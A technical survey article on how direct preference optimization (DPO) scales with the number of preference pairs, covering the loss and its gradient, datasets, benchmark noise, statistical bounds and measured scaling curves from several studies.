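# How the quality of direct preference optimization changes with the number of preference pairs

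## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and how quality is measured

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one labelled worse (the rejected answer). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it has since become a standard way to train open chat models. Pairs cost money because a person or a strong paid model has to judge them, so a team needs to know how buying more would affect the model's quality. A scaling curve, which plots a score against the number of pairs used in training, can help show this. Interpreting the curve requires checking what the horizontal axis counts and how noisy the scores are.

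A preference pair can be simple. For the prompt "Explain the tides in two sentences without using the word moon," the chosen answer might be "Gravity from nearby bodies in space stretches the oceans into two bulges. As the Earth turns, most coasts pass through both and get two high tides a day." The rejected answer could be the same text, except that it begins "The moon's gravity stretches the oceans." Both are fluent and accurate, but only the first follows the instruction. This pair is invented, but Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) made nearly 20,000 pairs in a similar way for *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for turning base models into assistants. They had GPT-4o rewrite a prompt so that one of its constraints no longer applied, then used the answer to the rewritten prompt as the rejected answer to the original.

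Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains that model to imitate good answers. DPO starts from the SFT model. Reinforcement learning often follows; in Tülu 3, the last stage gives a reward only when a program can verify that the answer is right. Quality can rise on one test and fall on another during the same stage, as it did when DPO was applied to the largest Tülu 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, rose from 30.4% after SFT to 49.8% after DPO and 51.4% after the last stage. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 63.4 to 59.9 during DPO, then rose to 67.3 after the last stage.

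### The loss and its gradient

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to raise the expected reward of its answers, with a penalty for departing from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. A setting called beta (β) controls the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues built on the exact solution to this problem. The best possible model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of the best model's probability for the answer to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

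The Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of comparisons, supplies the other half. It puts the probability that one answer beats another at σ(difference in reward), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the prompt's term cancels, and with it goes the need for a separate reward model. The loss for a single pair is then

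$$\ell(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one. The model being trained, with parameters θ, gives answer y the probability π_θ(y | x), and the reference model gives it π_ref(y | x). An answer's implicit reward is β times its log ratio, so βm is the gap between the two implicit rewards. Training minimises the average loss over all pairs.

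Each update follows the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = -\beta \, \sigma(-\beta m) \, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \big)$$

The bracket gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) weights the pair. At the first step the trained model and the reference model are identical, so m is zero and every pair has a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when βm reaches 2, and to below 0.02 when it reaches 4. A pair that the model ranks opposite to its label, with βm at −2, has a weight of 0.88, even if the label is mistaken. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

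A new pair changes the model little if it resembles pairs the model has already learned to rank by a wide margin, because its weight is small. How quickly the weight shrinks as the margin grows depends on β. With β at 0.1, a common choice, βm = 2 requires m = 20, which means that the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown by a factor of e^20, or nearly 500 million. Spread over an answer of 300 tokens (the word fragments that models process), that is only about 7% more probability per token. With β at 0.01, the same shift leaves the weight at 0.45. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Less is More* that a smaller β preserves useful gradients from pairs with wide margins. They also saw models produce garbled text at β = 0.01, since a weak penalty lets the model move further from its starting point.

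*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tracked the weight during training. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it stayed fairly high early on, fell gradually and then levelled off. The paper also averaged σ(βm)σ(−βm), which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero. In one DPO run, the average was 0.2499 over the first 83 steps and 0.237 over the rest. The signal in that run had weakened but was still substantial. If every pair had the same margin, an average of 0.237 would correspond to a weight of about 0.39, compared with 0.5 at zero margin.

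### Pairs, prompts and steps

Much of the research on DPO uses *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Its 63,967 prompts come from six public sources, and four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answered each one. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Four answers can form up to six pairs, and the dataset yields 340,025. DPO studies usually train on a much smaller "binarized" version, which keeps one pair per prompt, with the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected. Deng and colleagues report 61,135 training pairs in this version, and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) lists about 2,000 test pairs. Binarizing also discards information, as *Helpful or Safe?* points out, because it reduces four separate scores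 to a single label, which has to favour either helpfulness or safety where the two conflict.

A preference dataset can gain pairs without gaining prompts. Lambert and colleagues expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 180,000 and then 383,000 by recombining its answers to the same prompts, and the average score barely changed. Two datasets can also have the same prompts and about the same number of pairs but entirely different answers. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had the model they were about to train write five new answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, then paired the best and worst according to a reward model. Data built this way, with answers from the model being trained, is called on-policy.

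A third quantity is the number of training steps, where each step is one update of the model's parameters. The batch size is the number of pairs used in each update, and an epoch is one pass through the data, so the number of steps equals pairs times epochs, divided by batch size. At a batch size of 128, one epoch takes about 480 steps on UltraFeedback and about 2,120 on the 271,409 pairs used to train the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model.

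| Training run | Pairs | Epochs | Batch size | Steps (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of UltraFeedback | 6,000 | 1 | 128 | 47 |
| UltraFeedback, binarized | 61,135 | 1 | 128 | 480 |
| UltraFeedback, binarized, smaller batches | 61,135 | 3 | 32 | 5,730 |
| Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | 271,409 | 1 | 128 | 2,120 |
| Tülu 3, 70 billion parameters | 334,302 | 1 | 128 | 2,610 |

The third row follows the settings in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024). Their runs make twelve times as many updates as a single epoch at batch size 128 would on the same pairs, and more than twice as many as the larger Tülu 3 run. Adding pairs without changing the number of epochs also makes training longer, which confounds many scaling curves.

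### What the scores measure

The easiest check on a DPO run is the loss on pairs held back from training, but *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) calls it a poor proxy for win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Ranking accuracy, which is how often the model's implicit reward puts held-out pairs in the right order, has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model at several values of β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.005 raised ranking accuracy from 71.8% to 76.6%, but the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 14.0 to 12.4. A model can evidently get better at ranking answers without getting better at writing them, so the useful measures all evaluate text that the model writes.

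AlpacaEval 2 has 805 fixed prompts. The model under test and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of answers, giving a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities. It is sensitive to answer length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

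Their correction, the length-controlled win rate, fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with one term for the model, one for the difference in length and one for the difficulty of the prompt. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. This narrowed the range in the verbosity test to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction is incomplete, since in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) changing only the requested length moved one model's length-controlled score between 23% and 29%. Papers from 2026, such as *SP^2DPO*, still report both the raw and length-controlled win rates.

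A win rate also means little unless the reader knows which model the opponent was. Deng and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all of UltraFeedback, and it had a win rate of 81% against the much older text-davinci-003, the opponent in the original AlpacaEval. Their 8-billion-parameter model, after DPO on the same pairs, had a win rate of 15% against GPT-4 Turbo.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, in which a judge model rates answers to 80 questions, each with a follow-up, from 1 to 10, without comparing them to another model's answers. This scale is coarse for measuring gains from DPO. In the experiments of Meng and colleagues, DPO raised an instruction-tuned Mistral model from 17.1% to 26.8% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but only from 6.2 to 6.3 on MT-Bench with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The older GPT-4 rated the same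 two models 7.5 and 7.6. If MT-Bench scores stay flat as preference pairs are added, that is therefore weak evidence that the extra pairs had no effect.

To measure quality more broadly, researchers average scores from several benchmarks. The Tülu 3 average covers twelve scores for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction-following, chat and safety. A gain of ten points on AlpacaEval 2 therefore raises the average by only 0.8, and a loss on another benchmark can cancel it out. Scores also depend on how answers are marked. Lambert and colleagues found that a more forgiving way of extracting final answers could raise reported MATH scores by up to ten points.

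Measuring safety requires both the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, and over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. The Tülu 3 safety suite covers both, using a classifier to decide whether each response is a refusal. It includes 321 harmful prompts from the HarmBench benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model refused 94.4% of them after DPO, an attack success rate of about 5.6%. The suite also includes XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look unsafe, such as a question about killing a computer process. A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of 0% but would score only 44% on XSTest.

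### How much of a difference is noise

Any score from a finite set of prompts has sampling error. For a win rate p on n independent prompts, the standard error is at most √(p(1 − p)/n). On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, this bound is 1.8 points at a win rate of 50%, which gives a 95% interval of about ±3.5 points, and 1.4 points at a win rate of 20%. The formula is only a rough guide for the length-controlled win rate, which comes from a regression, but AlpacaEval's software prints a standard error for both the raw and length-controlled win rates, according to *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024).

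Comparing two dataset sizes means comparing two win rates, each with its own standard error. If the errors were independent, two win rates near 50% would have to differ by about 5 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The real threshold is usually somewhat lower, because both models answer the same prompts and tend to do well or badly on the same ones. Even so, a rise from 50% to 51% after doubling the data is not, by itself, good evidence that the extra data helped. Reducing the standard error of a single win rate to half a point would take 10,000 prompts.

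More test prompts would not remove the variation between training runs. Liu and colleagues trained their own version of Zephyr, a Mistral-based chat model trained on UltraFeedback. It scored 14.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, while the released Zephyr scored 13.4 in their evaluation. Meng and colleagues got 15.1 from a closely related recipe. All three models used preference pairs from the same dataset, and their scores differ by as much as many of the gains that papers attribute to better data.

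Results also vary with the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues repeated the SFT stage with different seeds and found benchmark averages between 59.8 and 60.1 for five 8-billion-parameter models, but between 70.0 and 72.6 for only three 70-billion-parameter models. DPO may vary more or less than SFT. Among the preference mixes they list for the smaller model, the best averaged 62.3 and the worst 60.5. That 1.8-point gap is much larger than the range across seeds at 8 billion parameters but smaller than the range at 70 billion, so a single run per dataset size is much weaker evidence for the larger model.

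## What statistical theory predicts as pairs are added

Suppose that people repeatedly compare the same two answers to one prompt and prefer the better one 75% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap in reward between the answers is the log-odds of that preference, log(0.75/0.25), which is 1.10. An estimate of this gap from n labels has a standard error of about 1/√(n × 0.75 × 0.25), which is 0.23 after 100 labels, 0.12 after 400 and 0.02 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, so starting from 100 labels, the first halving takes 300 more, the second 1,200 and the third 4,800.

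The loss in quality shrinks faster than the error in the estimate. DPO's objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model departs from the reference model. This objective is nearly flat close to the best model, so a small error in the log-odds lowers it by an amount proportional to the error squared. If β is 1 and the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the average shortfall is about 1/(2n), or 0.005 after 100 labels and 0.00125 after 400. Returns still diminish steeply. Going from 100 labels to 400 reduces the shortfall about three times as much as adding the next 9,600.

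### From one prompt to a whole model

A real dataset usually has one label per pair, spread over tens of thousands of prompts. The model can still pool those labels, because the same parameters determine its probabilities for every answer. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, proved that the 1/n rate carries over. Write J for the objective described above, π* for the model that maximises it and π̂ for the model that DPO produces from n pairs. Once n is large enough, with high probability,

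$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big)$$

The matrix I measures how strongly the model's answers depend on each direction in which its parameters can move, and Σ measures how much information the labelled pairs provide about that direction (Σ† is its inverse, where one exists). The trace is large if the answers depend heavily on directions about which the pairs provide little information. Han and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form for any method that learns from the same comparisons. Adding pairs therefore reduces the shortfall at a fixed rate, and the choice of pairs determines its starting size.

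These bounds assume that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, that some parameter setting reproduces the true preferences exactly, and that training reaches the one best setting for its data, which a single epoch on a large network does not do. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2025) instead bounds DPO's error on new pairs after a limited number of gradient steps. This bound depends on both the size and variety of the data, and a wider range of values or concepts is harder to learn.

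The strength of the penalty, β, also affects how many pairs are needed. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) derives a lower bound on DPO's shortfall with a term proportional to (d + 1)/(βn), where d is the number of parameters in a simplified model. A smaller β lets the model move further, so more pairs are needed to determine where it should go. For a cautious variant of DPO, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* gives two upper bounds, and the smaller one applies. If the squared error in the estimated reward gaps falls as 1/n, one bound falls as 1/√n and the other as 1/(βn). When β is small, the 1/√n bound can remain the smaller one up to large datasets. Doubling the pairs then cuts the bound by 29%, compared with 50% for the 1/(βn) bound.

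### Coverage

The constants in these bounds depend on coverage, which is whether the pairs include answers like those the trained model will give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) studied pairs generated by the reference model. Their strictest condition, global coverage, caps the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for every answer y and every possible model π. They proved that without this condition, DPO is not guaranteed to approach the best model. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs the cap only for models within a limited KL divergence of the reference model. This is because it samples answers during training and directly penalises departures from the reference model, whereas DPO's loss covers only the answers in its dataset.

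Global coverage can require a cap so large that any forecast based on it is useless. If the reference model gives each of the 300 tokens in some answer a probability of 0.5, the cap must be at least 2^300, or about 10^90. DPO works much better than that in practice because similar answers share parameters. Song and colleagues showed that this sharing can let DPO raise the probability of the best answer even if no pair contains it. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion in a theorem that treats each answer's probability separately. In that setting, a training step leaves a good answer's probability unchanged if the answer never appears in the data. Real models lie somewhere between these cases, and theory does not yet predict where.

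A simulation by Han and colleagues shows that poor coverage can limit the benefit of adding labels. The reference model gave most of its probability to a few answers, and the researchers compared several ways of choosing pairs. Results improved with more labels when they sampled uniformly from all pairs. Sampling answers in proportion to their probability under the reference model gave poor results, and adding labels barely helped.

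Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) proved in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that, in the worst case, any method using n pairs from the reference model is left with a KL divergence of order C/n from the target. The coverage constant C can grow like e^R, where R is the distance between the parameters of the target and the reference model, so each extra unit of distance can multiply the number of pairs needed by about 2.7. On-policy training, in which the model generates new pairs after each round, can improve coverage. The first round brings the model closer to the target, so its answers cover the target better and the next round of pairs is more informative.

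A fixed dataset needs on the order of C/ε² pairs to bring the parameters within a distance ε of the target, while repeated on-policy rounds need about C log(1/ε). At ε = 0.01, leaving out other constants, that is 10,000C pairs for the fixed dataset and 4.6C for the on-policy rounds. The theorem assumes a simple linear model and labels that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so it is much better evidence that on-policy rounds need fewer pairs than of how many fewer they need.

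### Errors that more pairs cannot remove

Adding pairs averages out random disagreement, like the 25% of votes for the worse answer in the opening example, but it doesn't correct mistakes in recording the votes. If annotators accidentally swap a fifth of the labels, the better answer wins 65% of the comparisons, and the estimated log-odds converge to 0.62 instead of 1.10. The two answers stay in the right order in this case, but a systematic bias can reverse them. If judges like long answers so much that they pick a better but shorter answer only 40% of the time, the estimate converges to −0.41, and extra labels make the wrong ranking more certain.

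DPO can also fail to match people's preferences when every label reflects the labeler's true preference, because it gives each answer a single score. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 75% of the time. To match the first two rates, A must score 1.10 above B, and B 1.10 above C. A then scores 2.20 above C, which implies that A beats C 90% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three preferences. With unlimited data and equal numbers of each comparison, DPO's best fit predicts 68% for A over B and for B over C, and 82% for A over C.

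Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this misfit with a quantity they call triangle-curl. For three answers, it adds the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. The sum is zero if scores can explain the preferences, and 1.10 in the example. Squaring it and averaging over random triples of answers gives the triangle-curl 𝓘. Their main theorem bounds how far DPO's loss on new pairs exceeds the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve. With probability at least 1 − α,

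$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; A \;+\; \tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I} \;+\; 8\,\mathfrak{R}_n \;+\; 2c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

The term A is the error from limited network size, which a larger network reduces. ℜ_n measures how well the network could fit random labels on n examples. It can grow with network size, but for a fixed network it typically shrinks as 1/√n. The last term allows for an unlucky sample, and c is the largest possible loss on one pair. As n grows, the last two terms vanish, while A and the triangle-curl term remain. Wills and colleagues also proved a lower bound proportional to 𝓘, assuming bounded scores and no near-unanimous preferences. Under those conditions, neither more pairs nor a bigger network can remove the error. They leave measuring triangle-curl in real datasets to future work, so the size of this lower bound in practice is unknown.

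The theorem describes the shape of the curve better than its height. With scores between −1 and 1 and α at 0.05, the last term alone is 0.024 at 60,000 pairs and 0.012 at 240,000. Wills and colleagues double the excess loss and take the square root to bound the shortfall in ranking accuracy, which could then be up to 22 percentage points at 60,000 pairs and 15 at 240,000. Actual shortfalls could be far smaller, and they would not translate directly into win rates.

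A separate problem arises if scores could explain the preferences but the network cannot represent those scores. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The model in the example has one adjustable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It therefore cannot raise the probability of the first answer without lowering that of the second, which has the highest reward.

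Suppose that almost all the pairs compare the first answer with the third. DPO raises θ to fit them, which makes the best answer less likely. If β is 1 and there are no other comparisons, the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. The model can get worse in this way even with unlimited, correctly labeled pairs. A different mix of pairs would lead to a different result. Language models have billions of parameters, but far fewer than there are possible answers, so similar conflicts can arise. Gopalan and colleagues designed a modified loss to avoid the problem, and it outperformed DPO on held-out preferences with real language models.

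### The quality of the chosen answers

A dataset can satisfy all these conditions and still contain few good answers. Pan and colleagues worked out where DPO ends up with unlimited data if, for each prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions, π_c and π_r:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_c(y \mid x)}{\pi_r(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

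If β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, the result is exactly π_c. More pairs bring the model closer to the chosen answers but never take it beyond them. At the smaller values of β that people normally use, the model can favour the best of the chosen answers far more strongly than the dataset does. At β = 0.1, for example, the exponent is 10, so an answer twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones has its weight multiplied by 1,024.

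Pan and colleagues provide stronger evidence from experiments that varied the quality of the pairs. They started from the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model and used 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, each with five answers ranked by a reward model. When the rejected answer was always the lowest-ranked, raising the chosen answer from second-lowest to highest increased the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. Changing the rejected answer while keeping the highest-ranked answer as the chosen one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

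Better chosen answers usually widen the quality gap too, so the researchers varied the two separately. Raising the quality of the chosen answers while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap while keeping the same chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4 points. These scores are averages over three random seeds. The effect was much weaker on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where replacing low-ranked chosen answers with top-ranked ones raised the score only from 79.3 to 80.4. For chat, though, better chosen answers can raise the plateau of the scaling curve without additional pairs.

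### How far the model may move

The bounds so far concern how quickly a model approaches its best version. Researchers have also studied how much reward a model can gain from a given amount of data. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the gold reward first rose roughly with √K, where K is the KL divergence from the starting model, and later fell. They also varied the amount of preference data but found no clear scaling law for its effect.

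Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model. It contains a large pool of possible answers, whose rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A learner gets M comparisons, between pairs picked without any knowledge of the rewards, and may then move up to a KL divergence of K from a base model that knows nothing about the rewards. The expected gain in reward, Δ, satisfies

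$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof derives each limit separately. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. Even a learner who knew the rewards of all the relevant answers could do no better than pick the best one, and the best of N normal draws is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average. The limit involving K arises similarly, because always picking the best of N equally likely answers requires a KL divergence of log N. Aouad and colleagues also constructed a dataset that achieves a gain of the same form, with √(2M) in place of 2M inside the logarithm. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √2 when M and K are large.

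If K is fixed, the bound on the gain stops rising once M reaches (e^K − 1)/(2p). The table shows the bound in standard deviations of reward, with p set to 0.01 for illustration.

| Comparisons (M) | K = 5 | K = 8 | No limit on K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.26 |
| 6,000 | 3.10 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| 600,000 | 3.16 | 4.00 | 4.33 |

Comparisons beyond about 7,400 do not raise the bound at K = 5, and those beyond about 149,000 do not raise it at K = 8. Even with no limit on K, each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before, with successive gains of 0.83, 0.67 and 0.57 standard deviations.

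DPO has no setting for K, which depends on β, the learning rate and the number of steps. Adding pairs while training for one epoch can therefore increase K along with M. If a DPO curve flattens, the added pairs may contain little new useful information, or the training settings may be keeping the model too close to its starting point. Rerunning the largest dataset with a smaller β would help distinguish these two causes.

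Several assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to DPO. It assumes that rewards are independent, so comparisons give no information about answers outside the dataset, whereas a language model learns patterns that carry over to new text. It also assumes that pairs are picked blindly, which rules out collecting new pairs where earlier ones left doubt. Finally, it assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution, which has no maximum, so reward can rise indefinitely, while a win rate cannot exceed 100%.

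The law nevertheless fitted experiments by Aouad and colleagues well. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of them. For each small model, they recorded the highest gold reward reached by choosing the answer it scored highest among N candidates, with N up to 8,192. For the smallest model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The first two are nearly tied, but √(log M) did better in tests on the two larger models. The trend also held when random label noise drawn from the Bradley–Terry model changed a third of the labels.

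The test prompts were new, so the small models must have generalised in a way the theorem does not account for. The fit is therefore better evidence for the curve than for the explanation behind it. Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model with DPO or use human preferences, and they leave both to future work.

### The expected curve

Most of these results point to a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the usual form for prediction error, which starts on a plateau when data are scarce, then falls as a power law and finally approaches a floor. For a score where higher is better, the last two phases look like this:

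$$S(n) = S_\infty - A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

S∞ is the ceiling set by label bias, misfit and the quality of the chosen answers, and A sets the size of the gap still to close. The exponent α is 1/2 or 1 in the simplest theories. If a model is 10 points below its ceiling at 1,000 pairs and α is 1/2, it will be 5 points below at 4,000, 2.5 at 16,000 and 1.25 at 64,000. The last step adds 48,000 pairs and gains 1.25 points. Two AlpacaEval win rates must differ by roughly 5 points to be told apart, so a measured curve could look flat from a few thousand pairs onwards while the true curve is still rising.

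Nobody appears to have fitted such a law to DPO's downstream scores. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the effect of data size on preference learning among the field's open problems and raises the question of whether alignment has an equivalent of Chinchilla, the DeepMind study on how to divide a training budget between model size and data. The √(log M) law has no ceiling until K becomes the limit. The four formulas that Aouad and colleagues compared did not include a power law with a floor, so their data do not show which shape is right, even for reward models.

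The closest measured power laws also come from models that judge answers instead of writing them. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs built from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The loss fell as a power law on tests where the rejected answer had a deliberate flaw. On questions with a verifiable answer, the larger models followed a power law on more tests than the smaller ones. On tests of subjective preference, which are the closest to a chat win rate, they found no scaling trend. They attribute this partly to some of those tests rewarding longer or richer answers, while their models became more neutral about style as the data grew.

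## Measured curves for chat and general benchmarks

In theory, scores should rise quickly with the first pairs and then level off. Testing this requires experiments that vary the number of pairs but keep the model, data source and training settings fixed. Few studies do all of this, and most that come close train models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on between a few hundred and 100,000 pairs.

### Random subsets of one pool

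The simplest design is to train on random fractions of a single pool. Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, did this with 67,248 training pairs from three public datasets: UltraFeedback (50,880 pairs), a question-answering set derived from OpenOrca (10,320), and Capybara, a set of conversational prompts (6,048). They trained OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an existing chat model, on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the pool, with three random seeds for each size. They had the judge compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's, instead of using MT-Bench's 1-to-10 ratings, and computed the score as the share of wins minus the share of losses.

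This margin generally grew with the amount of data, but the average curve dipped at 60% of the data (about 40,000 pairs) before recovering. Two of the three runs were closely correlated (0.94), while the third diverged from them between 40% and 80%. Ties became rarer up to 80%, so the smaller margin at 60% means the starting model won more often there.

Chance could easily produce a reversal at 40,000 pairs that disappears by 54,000, and a real one would be hard to explain. Each seed drew different pairs for the partial sets, and MT-Bench gives only 160 verdicts per run. If 40% of the verdicts are ties, the margin has a standard error of about 6 points. Averaging three runs reduces this error only partly, because all three use the same questions.

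The researchers repeated the experiment on each dataset separately, which took another 45 models.

| Training data | Pairs in the largest run | Peak margin | Mean margin over the five sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 6,048 | 7.5% | 4.9% |
| OpenOrca | 10,320 | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 50,880 | 8.3% | 7.6% |
| All three | 67,248 | 19.1% | 15.4% |

Size alone doesn't explain the jump in the last row well. UltraFeedback's mean is close to its peak, so its curve was nearly flat from about 10,000 pairs to 51,000, and a third more pairs of the same kind would probably have changed little. Capybara reached almost the same peak with an eighth as many pairs. The variety of sources fits the results better, because the three separate peaks add up to 24%, as if the model had learned something different from each source. But no run held the number of pairs fixed while changing the number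 of sources, and a difference of 11 points is not large when each score has a standard error of about 6.

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) applied the same design to a narrower skill, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 20% to 100% of two datasets meant to make the model hold its position against misleading arguments. Returns generally diminished as the data grew. With the dataset that taught resistance, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers soon levelled off, but the rate at which it accepted valid corrections kept falling. Measuring only the first rate would not have shown that the later pairs were still making the model more stubborn.

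### From dozens of pairs to tens of thousands

Splitting a pool into fifths shows little about the first few thousand pairs, where most of the gain should occur in theory. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) covered that range in *Human or Synthetic?* and used a much larger test. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B), with two seeds each, using SFT on the chosen answers and then DPO on the same pairs, so the curves combine the effects of both stages. A judge compared each model's answers with reference answers on 2,048 prompts, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

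The study chose its dataset sizes by cost. A synthetic pair, with two answers from an 8-billion-parameter model and a label from a larger one, cost about one cent for general helpfulness and two cents for summarization. Budgets of $100 to $1,000 bought roughly 9,800 to 98,000 helpfulness pairs. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. After that, the win rates of Llama and Qwen levelled off, while Olmo's fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at the largest size. In summarization, most of the gain came from the first 5,200 pairs or so, after which performance levelled off or declined slightly.

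The curve for human-labelled pairs had a different shape. At an estimated $1.30 each, the same budgets bought only 76 to 769 pairs, and models improved little when trained on that many pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset labelled by trained annotators with written guidelines. With 10,000 HelpSteer3 pairs, Llama and Qwen beat their best results from any number of synthetic pairs, but Olmo did not. Banerjee and colleagues report that models keep improving with more human data, but they tested no size between 769 and 10,000 on helpfulness, so the gain could have been gradual or mostly complete by 5,000.

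The next table gives more points on the curve for one model, Qwen. It shows the win rate after training on different numbers of human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts.

| Pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 76 | 33% |
| 230 | 20% |
| 769 | 28% |
| 3,000 | 31% |
| 6,000 | 42% |
| 8,000 | 45% |
| 10,000 | 52% |
| 12,000 | 53% |

Training on the first 230 pairs halved Qwen's win rate, which took about 6,000 pairs to return to its starting point. Qwen could already summarize before training, and Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset disrupted this ability before there was enough data to improve on it. SFT may have caused much of the drop, because at a batch size of 16 and two epochs, 230 pairs give DPO only about 29 updates, at a tenth of SFT's learning rate. Most of the later gain came between 3,000 and 10,000 pairs and would have been hard to predict from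 the scores up to 769 pairs, which were all below the starting point. Llama's and Olmo's scores on this task started near zero, changed little through 769 pairs, and rose sharply by 10,000.

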